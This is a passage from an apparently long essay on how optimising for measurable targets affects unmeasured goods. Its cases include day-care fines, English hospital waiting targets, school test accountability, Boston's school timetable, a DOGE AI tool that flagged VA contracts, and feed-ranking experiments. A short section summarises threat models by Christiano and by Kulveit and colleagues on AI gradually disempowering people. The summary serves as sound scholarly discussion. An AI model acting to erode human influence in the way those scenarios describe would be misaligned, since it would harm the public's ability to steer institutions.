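Lateness roughly doubled when parents had to pay for it, and it did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot rule out either. One is that parents learned how centres would respond to lateness, without any change in their values. Their contract did not mention lateness, so they may have feared that a centre would eventually exclude their child. A small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen, and removing it did not revive the fear.

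The other explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse. The fine turned it into a service they could buy whenever it was convenient, and they kept seeing it that way after it became free. A related experiment fits this account better. Gneezy and Rustichini paid people a flat fee to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Those offered an extra 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse than those offered nothing extra, although they had no hidden penalty to learn about.

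Later evidence is mixed. In an online survey that described the day-care situation, fines reduced the lateness respondents predicted for themselves, but the effect disappeared when the fine was removed. However, people may not accurately predict how they will behave on a busy afternoon. *Fee vs Fine* reports an experiment in which monetary penalties weakened some participants' restraint but led others to stop taking money. The penalties changed what participants saw as the social norm, which explained part of both effects.

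### Is it wrong to adopt a metric?

*Is “Value Capture” a Convincing Objection to Gamification?*, an unsigned essay, argues that Nguyen is wrong about when people reflect. Someone who buys a Fitbit may think carefully about her health beforehand, and then save effort by following the number. A person who decides once to eat the same breakfast every day has not stopped thinking for herself. According to the essay, there is no moral problem if someone adopts a metric willingly and periodically checks that her reasons still hold.

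Nguyen could accept much of this. If she checks the metric against her richer goals and would drop it if it failed them, she does not meet his definition of capture. Willingness matters less to him, because a value can fit a person badly even if she chose it freely. But capture may affect the check itself. John and Shelley could review their Fitbits every January, but if they now judge a year by its steps, they will conclude that the Fitbits are serving their goals.

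Clear metrics also help outsiders hold institutions to account. An applicant with lawyers in the family can ask them about a law school, but one without such contacts may have only the published figures. If those figures show that half of the graduates have no job, she can ask the dean why. Nguyen agrees that numbers help people who share little background communicate. But outsiders only need to be able to read the number to hold the school to account, and the dean does not have to make it the school's purpose. That is hard to avoid, though, when a school loses donors after falling in the rankings.

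Nguyen says that value capture is not always wrong, and that a precise shared target can be worth its drawbacks, as with carbon emissions or vaccination rates. He is much more doubtful about shared targets for fitness, music or family life. He recommends "value federalism", in which people pursue some values on a large scale and others locally or alone. The unsigned essay replies that scale is only loosely related to whether a simple metric helps. For example, someone trying to stop smoking may do best with a crude daily count, even though the goal is personal.

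Another objection is that people have always got their values from outside, through parents, friends and religions. Nguyen agrees, but his test for capture is whether people adapt the values they receive. A friend taught him to love jazz, and he does not count this as capture because he went on to develop his own taste. A nun who follows the written rule of her order exactly seems to meet his definition of capture, but she may think that adjusting the rule to suit herself would defeat its purpose. Nguyen can reply that capture has benefits as well as costs, but then showing that a metric has captured someone does not establish that they are worse off.

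### Changed values or changed behaviour?

One way to distinguish capture from pressure is to remove the incentive and see what people do. If applicants and donors stopped reading the law school rankings, deans who had only been under pressure would have reason to return to their old missions. But behaviour that continues after the incentive is gone does not prove capture. The day-care parents may have kept arriving late because they had learned that lateness had no serious consequences, and a school that has closed its community programme may lack the staff to reopen it.

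A more direct test would ask people, privately and with nothing at stake, to judge cases in which the number and the goal differ. A general questionnaire about values would be less useful, because people with application capture still give their old answers. Researchers could show Ruth and Omar the records of two clinics, one that saw more patients and one whose patients recovered more often, and ask which did better. If Omar chose the busier clinic but changed his mind when someone pointed out the difference, he would have been making the kind of mistake that surrogation experiments study. If he understood the difference and still preferred the busier clinic, his values would be a more likely explanation.

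The strongest evidence would come from recording people's values before a metric is introduced. Researchers could ask volunteers to describe a good year of exercise, then give everyone a step counter but hide the count from a randomly chosen half. A year later, they could remove the counters and ask everyone how the year had gone. If the volunteers who saw their counts were more likely than the others to call a year good when it was poor by their original descriptions, and still did so months later, that would be good evidence that the count had changed what they valued.

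Evidence that counting steps had changed what volunteers value would not show that they had changed for the worse. Some might have discovered that they love long walks, which is the kind of learning from experience that Nguyen recommends. Researchers would also need to ask what the volunteers now liked about walking, and whether they would still choose it if nobody counted the steps.

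## The political view

Writers who take the political view think the main questions about an optimising system are who set its target and who can refuse it. The couple with the Fitbits set their own daily goal and could take the devices off, but most people subject to such a system did not choose its target and cannot easily leave. A pupil can't pick her school's start time, for example, and a veteran can't decide which contracts his hospital keeps.

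The political complaint is about who sets the objective, and it can remain even when the objective is complete. If the clinic's manager added continuity of care to the timetabling program, the program would no longer ignore it, but a patient could still ask why the manager alone had decided how much continuity was worth.

### Choices inside the model

In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) look for value judgements at every stage of an optimisation, from choosing what to measure to acting on the answer. They describe six problems that designers tend to neglect.

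Designers can misspecify values, most simply by leaving one out. A shirt company that minimises the cost of its cloth may switch to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The equations are the same whether the company knew about the conditions or never asked, so nobody can tell from them whether the omission was careless or deliberate.

Designers can also put a value in the wrong part of the model. Laufer and colleagues compare a private bus company, which maximises profit while meeting a minimum level of service to poor neighbourhoods, with a public agency that maximises service within a budget. Suppose a city has 40 buses, and each earns £100 a day on a busy route but loses £60 a day in a poor neighbourhood. If the company must run at least 10 buses in poor neighbourhoods, it will run exactly 10 there and make £2,400 a day. An agency that only has to break even can run 25 there. Both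 models include money and access, but the company has no reason to provide more than the minimum service.

Another problem is where designers draw the boundary of a decision. A transport authority might choose how many lanes to reserve for shared cars before it sets the toll, although each choice changes the traffic that the other depends on. Designers can also leave out a decision's later effects. Predictive policing software sends officers to places where police recorded crime in the past. The officers then record more crime there, so the software sends them back.

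Most models also have a single decision-maker, which hides conflicts of interest. A company board without union members may decide that earnings are best paid to shareholders, while a board with them may raise wages. Staffing software often treats workers' hours as quantities that a manager can allocate freely, which presupposes the manager's authority.

Mismeasurement can harm one group more than others. Laufer and colleagues cite Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues' study of an algorithm that American health systems used to decide which patients needed extra help. Its designers trained it to predict future health costs instead of health needs. Because Black patients had historically had less access to care, the algorithm recommended extra help for too few of them.

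The fifth problem arises when computing the exact answer would take too long. Programs then solve a simplified version of the task or stop at a nearly optimal answer. This is harmless if the designers can guarantee, for example, that the answer is worth at least 90% of the best one. Without a guarantee, a company may describe a plan as optimal when a much better one exists.

People treat the word "optimal" as a moral justification. Laufer and colleagues point out that any decision is the best answer to some optimisation problem. A manager who already wants to close a clinic on Fridays only has to choose constraints and an objective that make Friday the optimal day to close.

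A defender of optimisation could reply that several of these problems are ordinary engineering faults. Careful designers report their approximations and check their measurements, and Laufer and colleagues do not claim that the choices in a model are always harmful. Their examples also don't show how often the harm occurs. The political argument is strongest for questions that technical skill cannot settle, such as whether to give poor neighbourhoods a minimum number of buses or as many as the city can afford.

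### Why officials use numbers

Officials present objectives as neutral even though they contain many judgements. The historian Theodore Porter offered an explanation in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He argued that officials turn to strict numerical rules mostly when outsiders distrust them, while experts with secure positions usually prefer their own judgement. One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which had to defend its dams and harbours to Congress. As railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked its projects, it came under pressure to make its cost-benefit calculations more uniform. An engineer who could point to a calculation seemed not to have made the decision himself. The calculation might also have stopped him from approving a dam as a favour to a friend, so the appearance of impartiality was not always false.

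In *Thinking Like an Economist* (2022), the sociologist Elizabeth Popp Berman traces how efficiency became a standard for American policy. In 1961 analysts from the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, brought a budgeting system to the Pentagon that compared programmes by their costs and results. President Johnson told civilian agencies to adopt it in 1965. The system did not last, but the policy offices and university courses that grew up around it did. Meanwhile, other economists changed the law on monopolies. American courts had once blocked mergers partly to protect small firms or limit the power of large ones, but by the 1980s they mainly considered efficiency and prices.

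Berman argues that this way of reasoning looked neutral but pushed aside claims about rights, equality and universal services. She also thinks it restrained Democrats more than Republicans, who were more willing to ignore it when it didn't suit them. Business lobbying and the inflation of the 1970s pushed policy in a similar direction, and their influence is hard to separate from that of economists in a history of this kind.

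Tinline's essay in The Ideas Letter is more concerned with private companies. He uses "social optimization" for the belief that optimisation can transform society as a whole. Employers give couriers and warehouse workers running scores so that they compete continually, while apps encourage everyone to improve their own sleep and health. Tinline objects that this makes individuals responsible for improving society and distracts from questions about who has power. He gives an example of such questions being dismissed, quoting the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who complained that "corporate power" does not add up to anything measurable.

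Tinline compares social optimisation to social Darwinism, which late nineteenth-century American industrialists used to present their dominance as a law of nature. The comparison suggests a motive for exaggerating what optimisation can do, but it does not show that any particular use is mistaken. Tinline himself notes that Dantzig was a state planner and that the method does not require a private or individual objective.

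### Boston's school timetable

In 2016 Boston's public schools spent $120 million on transport and used 650 buses to carry nearly 30,000 pupils. The district staggered school hours so that each bus could make several trips, and it had not reorganised the schedule since 1990. Wealthier and whiter schools tended to have the later, more popular start times. The law professor Ellen Goodman describes the attempt to change the schedule in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) and a companion essay.

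After a public consultation, the district held a contest, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. Their program planned bus routes and start times. It aimed to start more high schools after 8 a.m., send fewer young children home after 4 p.m., accommodate pupils with special needs, cut costs and distribute the best start times more fairly. It could search about 10¹²⁰ possible timetables in half an hour. According to The Regulatory Review, officials said they had chosen these goals over others, including "minimizing overall change in the system", so they had left stability out deliberately.

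The new timetable was much better by the district's measures. Under the old one, 39% of white pupils started between 8 and 9 a.m., and white pupils were the only group for whom this was the most common slot. Under the new one, about 54% of pupils in each major racial and ethnic group would have started in that slot.

The district published the new school hours in December 2017, for the following autumn. WBUR (2017) reported that 105 of the city's 125 schools would have new hours. Some elementary schools would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30. Parents with several children faced up to three bus schedules, and some teenagers would finish too late for their jobs or sports. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and protesters at a school committee meeting held signs such as "Families over algorithms".

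The MIT researchers noticed that most of the critics came from wealthier parts of the city. But the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, also opposed the plan, because poorer households had less flexibility to adjust. The district's equity figures could not show this, because a pupil who moved from 8:30 to 7:15 counted the same whether her mother could start work at any time or would lose her job if she changed shifts.

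The plan lasted about two weeks after the school committee unanimously approved it. In a statement quoted in Boston Magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won't Change Start Times in 2018*, superintendent Tommy Chang said it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The district kept the new bus routes, which removed about 50 buses and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. It dropped the new start times, giving up as much as $15 million in further savings.

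Joi Ito, a professor at MIT, thought people would have agreed the plan was better on the whole if they had understood its aims. Goodman is less sure. The consultation reached about 10,000 people, but most of its questions were about goals in the abstract, and families could not try out the program to see what each goal would mean for them. She also allows that perhaps no explanation would have been enough. The researchers could have rerun the program giving more weight to stability, with some loss of equity, but the district had not asked them to.

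### The Veterans Affairs contracts

Patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had no public list of the contracts it planned to cancel, whereas Boston parents could at least find their child's school on a list nine months before anything changed. In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days, as part of an efficiency drive led by the new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). DOGE sent the VA a software engineer, Sahil Lavingia, who had no experience of health care or government. On his second day he wrote an AI tool to pick out contracts that the VA might cancel. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and a list of more than 2,000 contracts that the tool had labelled "munchable".

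Lavingia had prompted a language model to flag contracts that did not directly support patient care, or that provided services VA staff could perform themselves. The model received only about the first 2,500 words of each contract and no information about which services the hospitals depended on or which the law required.

ProPublica analysed the instructions and described some of the results. The model flagged office internet services because they were "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". It flagged a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, even though it had extracted no details about that contract. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. It also flagged more than 500 because VA staff could supposedly take over the work, while the department had a hiring freeze and planned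 to cut about 80,000 jobs.

The tool labelled contracts one at a time and had no total to maximise, so it was not strictly an optimiser. Somebody still had to decide what counted as waste and which mistakes to correct. ProPublica found that Lavingia and his colleagues clarified the instructions only where the model had flagged too few contracts, not where it had flagged useful ones by mistake.

It is uncertain how much harm the tool did. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in developing cancer treatments. The VA may have cancelled some of them for other reasons. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes but said that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it. The VA said that its cancellations would not harm veterans' care and would free billions of dollars for it.

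Outsiders have found it hard to check these claims. Democrats on a Senate committee counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than appeared on the VA's own lists, and lawmakers told ProPublica and others at a public forum that the department was still withholding details. The Project on Government Oversight, an advocacy group, reported in *VA's DOGE Cuts Sting and Will Reduce Efficiency* that the VA's total spending on contracts was rising. In August 2026 Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found in *DOGE Wall of Receipts* that DOGE's savings figures across the government were unreliable. For example, DOGE had claimed $1.7 billion in savings from a military health contract that nobody had ended or reduced. GAO's detailed sample of contracts included none from the VA.

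The ability to refuse also depends on who bears the burden of proof. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Algorithms Rule, Values Can Wither* describes robodebt, an Australian system that looked for overpaid benefits by comparing people's reported income with tax records. Officials used to investigate discrepancies before demanding money. Robodebt treated every discrepancy as a debt unless the recipient could prove otherwise, in some cases for payments made seven years earlier. In 2020 the government said it would refund 470,000 wrongly issued debts, worth 721 million Australian dollars.

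### When nobody chooses

In these cases, officials set a target and could have set a different one. Competition can remove a good even when no one wants to lose it. Suppose two delivery firms both give their drivers paid rest breaks. A firm that drops the breaks can cut its prices and win customers. The table gives invented annual profits in millions of pounds, with firm A's first:

| | B keeps breaks | B drops breaks |
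| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps breaks | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| A drops breaks | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B keeps its breaks, A earns £8 million by dropping its own and £6 million by keeping them. If B drops its breaks, A earns £4 million by dropping its own and £2 million by keeping them. A therefore earns £2 million more by dropping breaks whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both drop them and earn £4 million each, although each would have earned £6 million if both had kept them. A kinder manager at A would not save the breaks for long if her firm could not survive on the £2 million it would earn when B dropped its own.

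Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) collects many traps of this kind, including arms races and fish farms that pollute a shared lake. In each one, competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something they value. Those who refuse fall behind, and once everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody has an advantage. Alexander thinks four things have limited the damage: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers or voters, and agreements between competitors. He worries that technology will weaken these protections. For example, drivers' need for sleep limits how long a delivery firm can make them work, and driverless vans remove that limit.

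The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applies a similar argument to machine learning in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He expects AI to make measurable goals much easier to pursue, and to help less with others. Police could become very good at reducing reported crime without preventing much crime, and companies could raise profits by manipulating their customers. Organisations that pursued measurable goals would outcompete the rest. Christiano suggests that people would probably notice something was wrong, but that by then their own reasoning might have little influence over society's direction. He presents this as a plausible story and offers no data on how likely it is.

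In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues try to explain why people might be unable to change course. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems took over most of this work, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people wanted. These changes could reinforce each other. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers could spend the money lobbying for favourable laws. This could happen without any AI system planning a takeover, and elections might continue while having less and less influence on what happens.

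Kulveit and colleagues compare this to governments that rely on oil revenue instead of taxes, which are often less responsive to their citizens. Norway is an exception, since it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them afterwards. This suggests governments have reasons to serve people besides needing them, but it does not show that existing institutions would survive a much larger change.

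### Replies to the political view

If a law fined each delivery firm £3 million for dropping rest breaks, either firm would earn more by keeping them, whatever its rival did. Laws have stopped such races before. In Britain, the Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited the working day of women and young people in textile mills. John Fielden, who led the campaign in Parliament, owned cotton mills. An owner who shortened hours alone risked losing business to his rivals, but the Act applied to them too.

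Unions and consumers have done something similar without legislation. In 1898 American mineworkers won an eight-hour day through an agreement that covered competing mines in several states. In 1990, after a consumer boycott, the three largest American tuna canners said they would stop buying tuna from boats that killed dolphins to catch it.

These remedies worked because politicians needed votes, mine owners needed miners and canners needed customers. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could reduce this dependence, so past successes are only partly reassuring. A law also binds only the competitors it covers, so a British act could not shorten the working day in a foreign mill. But some races benefit the public. Customers of the two delivery firms would pay less once the breaks were gone, and if the firms had been competing to cut something less valuable than rest, most people might welcome the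 result.

Another reply is that officials without a numerical target can also serve the powerful or make mistakes. POGO reports that the VA cancelled suicide-prevention services in early March 2025 and reversed the decision a week later. Lavingia had not yet arrived, so his tool could not have caused the cancellation. Critics of an algorithm have to compare it with how people would otherwise have decided, and a written objective at least gives them something to dispute.

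Boston's old timetable, which no algorithm had produced, also disadvantaged some people. When Chang withdrew the new plan, he said that the existing times still included "institutional inequities", according to WHDH. Many high school pupils continued to start before 8 a.m. Refusing a new plan keeps the existing arrangement in place, and people who benefit from that arrangement may be better placed to refuse.

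Two of the researchers who had worked in Boston took a different approach in San Francisco. According to UVA Darden, the business school where one of them now teaches, they gave district officials a spreadsheet in which they could tick the conditions they wanted and see a new timetable in under a minute. In April 2021, the district chose a plan that replaced as many as 18 start times with three and saved nearly $5.5 million a year. A year later, a survey suggested that most elementary school parents and staff approved. San Francisco had some advantages, because a state law required later starts and its schools were teaching online when the planning began. Parents still depended on officials to choose the right conditions.

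## Do unmeasured goods fall in practice?

A year after San Francisco changed its school hours, people there had both the transport bill and a survey of parents and staff. Most organisations that pursue a measured goal never collect evidence like the survey. Without it, they cannot test the prediction behind the theorems of the incomplete-objective view, that strong pressure on a measured good lowers the goods left out of the measure. Researchers have tested this prediction in some hospitals, schools, online platforms and firms, and the results vary widely.

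### How to detect a fall

Suppose a school earns a bonus for its marks on a maths test, and the average rises from 50 to 60 in three years. Pupils may know more maths, or teachers may have drilled them in the kinds of question this test tends to ask. A second test on the same syllabus, with no reward attached, can help distinguish the two. If its average also rises by 10, pupils probably know more maths. If its average stays the same, the gain is specific to the first test, and education researchers call such a gain score inflation. If history marks have dropped, the school may have taken time from history to teach maths.

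Outside schools, researchers can use death records or surveys in place of the second test. Nobody should gain from raising the second measure, because then it would be a target too. Researchers also need to estimate what would have happened without the target, for example by looking at a neighbouring country that didn't set one.

The design has weaknesses. Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count, so flat marks can hide real learning. Researchers can also study an omitted good only if somebody recorded it. Most of the evidence is therefore about goods that an organisation could have measured but didn't reward, and much less of it is about goods such as trust.

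### Gaming in English hospitals

In 2000 the British government set out to shorten waits in England's National Health Service (NHS). From 2001, under a system that became known as "targets and terror", it published a star rating for each NHS organisation. The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets, and managers who missed them risked losing their jobs.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the official share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. In 2004/05, the official share who spent less than four hours was 96%, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported this.

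Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening ranged from less than 10% to more than 50% across services.

False response times corrupt the indicator, but Campbell's law also predicts damage to the activity itself. Bevan and Hood found examples of this damage. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances for new calls. One major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and probably more. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of shift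 from unmeasured to measured work.

Bevan and Hood could not say how common such cases were. Nobody systematically audited the figures, so evidence came from scattered inquiries, which found gaming in 7% to 33% of the organisations they examined. When a hospital reported meeting its target, a minister could not tell whether care had improved throughout, had got worse wherever there was no target, or had not changed at all except in the reported figures.

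### England and Scotland

England and Scotland shared a health policy until 1999, when Scotland took control of its own. Scottish ministers kept a 12-month guarantee for planned hospital treatment, but they did not publish each hospital's waits or threaten its managers. In England, the longest permitted wait fell from 18 months in 2001 to 6 months at the end of 2005. It fell again to 18 weeks in 2008, according to the Office of Health Economics in *You Don’t Always Get What You Want*.

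*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) used difference-in-differences to compare the change in England with the change in Scotland. If the average wait falls by 5 days in the country with the policy and rises by 10 in the other, the policy's estimated effect is a 15-day reduction. This assumes that both countries would have followed the same trend without the policy.

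By this method, the targets reduced the average wait for planned treatment by 13 days. The 90th-percentile wait, which only one in ten patients exceed, fell by 55 days. The shortest waits grew by about a day.

Most of the 13 days came from longer waits in Scotland. Once the model allows for a yearly trend shared by both countries, the average Scottish wait rose by about 12 days after the policy began, and the English one fell by less than a day. The targets may still explain the difference, because waits in Wales and Northern Ireland changed much as they did in Scotland, which suggests that England's would have grown too without them. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), by the same researchers, found that the comparison depended on whether it used published or unpublished data, but with either, long waits in England became less common relative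 to Scotland.

Propper and colleagues then looked for losses elsewhere. Hospitals could have made room for patients on the waiting list by treating fewer emergencies or by sending people home sooner, but neither emergency admissions nor length of stay changed detectably relative to Scotland. Planned admissions rose by 11%. The death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of 1.7%. Among emergency patients with heart attacks, it fell by 2.1 points from an average of 15.8%.

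It is safer to conclude that quality held steady among the patients who were treated than that the targets saved those lives. Some English hospitals were under much more pressure than others, because a larger share of their patients would exceed the limit unless treated within the next three months. Propper and colleagues found no significant relationship between this pressure and several measures of mortality.

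Pressure did affect how hospitals managed their lists. When the share of patients at risk of waiting longer than the limit rose by one percentage point, a typical hospital admitted about 40 more patients in a quarter. It also removed 14 more from the list and suspended 8 more, whose waiting time then stopped counting. Propper and colleagues think this was either better management or too small to affect overall outcomes. But they acknowledge that their quality measures are crude and cover only patients who received treatment. The measures would therefore miss anyone who was removed from a list and never had the operation.

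Bevan and Hood's findings are compatible with this comparison, because a study of averages can show that the targets did not ruin hospital care but will miss severe harm to a few people. If a hospital treats 50,000 people a year and 25 of them lose their sight, its death rate will not change.

### The four-hour rule

From 2004, the same programme of reform required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours. The government lowered the target to 95% in 2010. One medical student complained that a patient's name lit up "like a Christmas tree" after three hours, and that managers did not care about a man having a heart attack as long as he left the department.

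Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, examined 24.7 million visits to English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The target covered the whole country and there were no good data from before it, so they could not make a comparison like the one with Scotland. Instead, they used a large spike in the number of patients leaving just before four hours. They drew a smooth curve through the waits well before and after that point to estimate how many patients would have left at each time without the target.

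Patients who wait longer tend to be sicker, so Gruber and colleagues had to adjust for this when estimating the target's effect on deaths. In an invented example, 1,000 patients leave between three and four hours. Of these, 600 would have left by then anyway and have a 2% risk of death. The other 400 would have left later without the target and have a 4% risk. If the target had no effect on deaths, about 28 of the 1,000 would be expected to die. If only 24 do, the target appears to have prevented 4 deaths. Gruber and colleagues found an effect of about this size. Among patients whom the target affected, deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, and waits fell by 21 minutes on average.

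The target distorted medical decisions too. Doctors admitted 12% more of the affected patients to hospital wards without a significant increase in treatment, so many of these admissions seem to have been made to meet the target. The extra admissions raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5%. If the reduction in deaths lasted only a year and there were no later costs, each extra year of life cost about $43,000, which is cheap by American standards and near the upper limit of what Britain usually pays.

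To find out why fewer patients died, Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients. Waiting times and mortality fell most for patients with more serious diagnoses, but their admissions did not rise more than other patients' did. When wards were crowded, the target increased admissions less but reduced deaths by about as much. Both comparisons suggest that faster treatment was the cause, but they do not establish causation, according to a summary on VoxEU. A later study of more than five million English patients, described by HealthExec, also found only a correlation, with one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after they arrived.

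The main assumption is that patients whom staff rushed through were similar to those who still waited more than four hours. The rushed patients were close in age to the others but had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated benefit too small if this mattered at all. The study covers only the immediate effect of the incentive, because it holds fixed the staff and computer systems that hospitals had acquired to meet the target. It cannot show whether spending the money for those elsewhere would have saved more lives. The version published in 2023 reports the same reductions in waiting times and deaths.

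### Schools and the second test

Schools come closest to the ideal design, because pupils often sit one test that matters to their school and another that does not. In 1996 Chicago began to hold back low-scoring pupils and put low-scoring schools on probation. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), Brian Jacob found that maths and reading marks rose sharply on the test the city used for these decisions. Younger pupils made no comparable gains on a state test with lower stakes. Their answers to individual questions suggested that they had improved at skills specific to the city's test and tried harder on it. Teachers also moved time away from science and social studies, which didn't count.

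A school can also raise its average without teaching anyone. If nine pupils score 60 and one scores 20, the average is 56, and it becomes 60 if the weakest pupil stays at home. Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond (2008), in *Accountability Texas-style*, studied a large urban district in Texas where elementary schools disproportionately excluded low achievers from the state's high-stakes test, using special education and language exemptions, among other routes. Gains on the state test did not appear on the Stanford Achievement Test, which had no such stakes.

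Score inflation is not inevitable. In 2002 the No Child Left Behind Act made every American state test pupils in maths and reading and publish each school's results (Education Next, *When Does Accountability Work?*). Some states already had similar systems, so Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) could compare them with states where the pressure was new. They found that by 2007 the law had raised nine- and ten-year-olds' maths scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil past about 9% of other pupils. They found no improvement in reading, which schools also had an incentive to raise. The maths result is good evidence of learning because it comes from a national test on which schools had nothing at stake, but it does not show what happened in subjects other than maths and reading.

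Targets based on a pass mark also give teachers a reason to favour pupils close to it. Suppose a teacher has time to help one pupil, the pass mark is 60, and three pupils are likely to score 25, 57 and 90. Only help for the pupil on 57 is likely to raise the pass rate. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) found that after both the 1996 reforms in Chicago and No Child Left Behind, the city's reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest. The evidence on the strongest was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach concluded that the choice of pass mark determines how much time teachers give to pupils of different abilities.

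This finding concerns how a measured good is distributed, and it doesn't show whether pupils in the middle learned more maths or only more about the test. *Measure for Measure* (Jennings and Sohn, 2014) compared high-stakes tests with low-stakes tests of similar skills. Pressure on schools changed the gap between stronger and weaker pupils on the high-stakes tests but had no effect on it in the low-stakes ones. At least some of the advantage that teachers gave to pupils near the pass mark therefore seems not to have carried over to the low-stakes tests.

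Even a low-stakes test is only a proxy for what people hope school will do for children. David Deming, Sarah Cohodes, Jennifer Jennings and Christopher Jencks followed Texas high school pupils from the 1990s until they were 25, in what Education Next (2015) called the first look at the long-term effects of test-based accountability. Pupils in schools that risked the state's lowest rating did better on the test. Years later, they were more likely to have a degree and had higher earnings, which the schools had not been rewarded for.

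Pressure to reach a higher rating had no such benefit on average, and low-scoring pupils ended up with less education and lower earnings. Schools close to the higher rating placed more of these pupils in special education, where their marks did not count. A school near the bottom had so many low scorers that it could probably avoid a failing rating only by teaching them, while a better school could improve its figures by leaving a few out. That explanation fits the results, but Deming and colleagues could not test it by assigning ratings at random.

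Most of this research covers policies that are now 20 or 30 years old. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (2026) notes that American states' policies have become even more varied since the pandemic, so older findings may not hold for any particular state today.

### A health algorithm that predicted costs

Unlike the staff of a hospital or school, an algorithm optimises only its proxy. The one that Laufer and colleagues cited predicted health costs to find patients who needed extra help. It predicted those costs well, and Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that it did so about equally well for Black and white patients.

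The independent measure was the number of chronic illnesses in each patient's records. At the score for automatic referral to extra help, Black patients had about 26% more of these illnesses than white patients, because poorer access to care had kept their costs down. If the hospital had referred equally sick patients at equal rates, the Black share of automatic referrals would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

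The company that made the algorithm confirmed the problem in its own national data. It worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to try a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and this reduced the bias by 84%. New York's regulators wrote to the company's owner about the algorithm within days of the study's publication. A 2024 federal rule requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination resulting from the use of such tools.

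The study compares one objective with another. It does not show whether the hospital was better at finding sick Black patients before it used an algorithm, so it is weak evidence that care got worse. It does strongly support the claim that a program can be accurate about its proxy and still make serious mistakes about the goal. The better version used data that the company already had, so the omitted good could have been measured without collecting anything new.

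### Engagement and what users say they want

Social media companies rank posts partly by engagement, meaning how likely a user is to click, like, reply or share. In February 2023 Smitha Milli and colleagues asked about 800 Twitter users to judge both the posts that Twitter's algorithm had put at the top of their feeds and the latest posts from the accounts they followed. They published the results in the journal PNAS Nexus in 2025.

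Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political posts. Of the political posts it selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said these posts made them feel worse about people on the other side. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger and hostility but tended to show people more of their own side's views, so this ranking also neglected a good, exposure to opposing views.

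The comparison depends on what people say they want, and they may believe their taste is better than it is. It also measures single posts, not the effects of using a platform for months. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual engagement-based one for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw fewer uncivil posts but more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and their feelings about the other side did not change detectably.

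Newer experiments suggest that small changes in ranking can affect feelings, and that switching an algorithm off may not undo its effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to change how often about 1,250 users of X (formerly Twitter) saw posts hostile to the other party during the 2024 campaign. Seeing fewer of these posts for ten days made people feel about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement and made some political opinions more conservative, but switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. This may be partly because people kept following accounts the algorithm had introduced them to.

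### Predictable hours at Gap

Shops often plan shifts with software designed to match staffing to customer numbers. A revised sales forecast can change someone's working hours at short notice. The software's objective includes labour costs and sales, but not whether an employee can arrange childcare or a second job.

A trial at the clothing company Gap increased the omitted good, stable schedules, and measured the effect on sales. Joan Williams, Susan Lambert, Saravanan Kesavan and colleagues worked with 28 stores in Chicago and San Francisco between late 2015 and the summer of 2016. All the stores gave two weeks' notice of shifts. In 19 randomly chosen stores, managers also tried to keep shifts the same from week to week, let staff swap shifts through an app and offered some staff a minimum number of hours.

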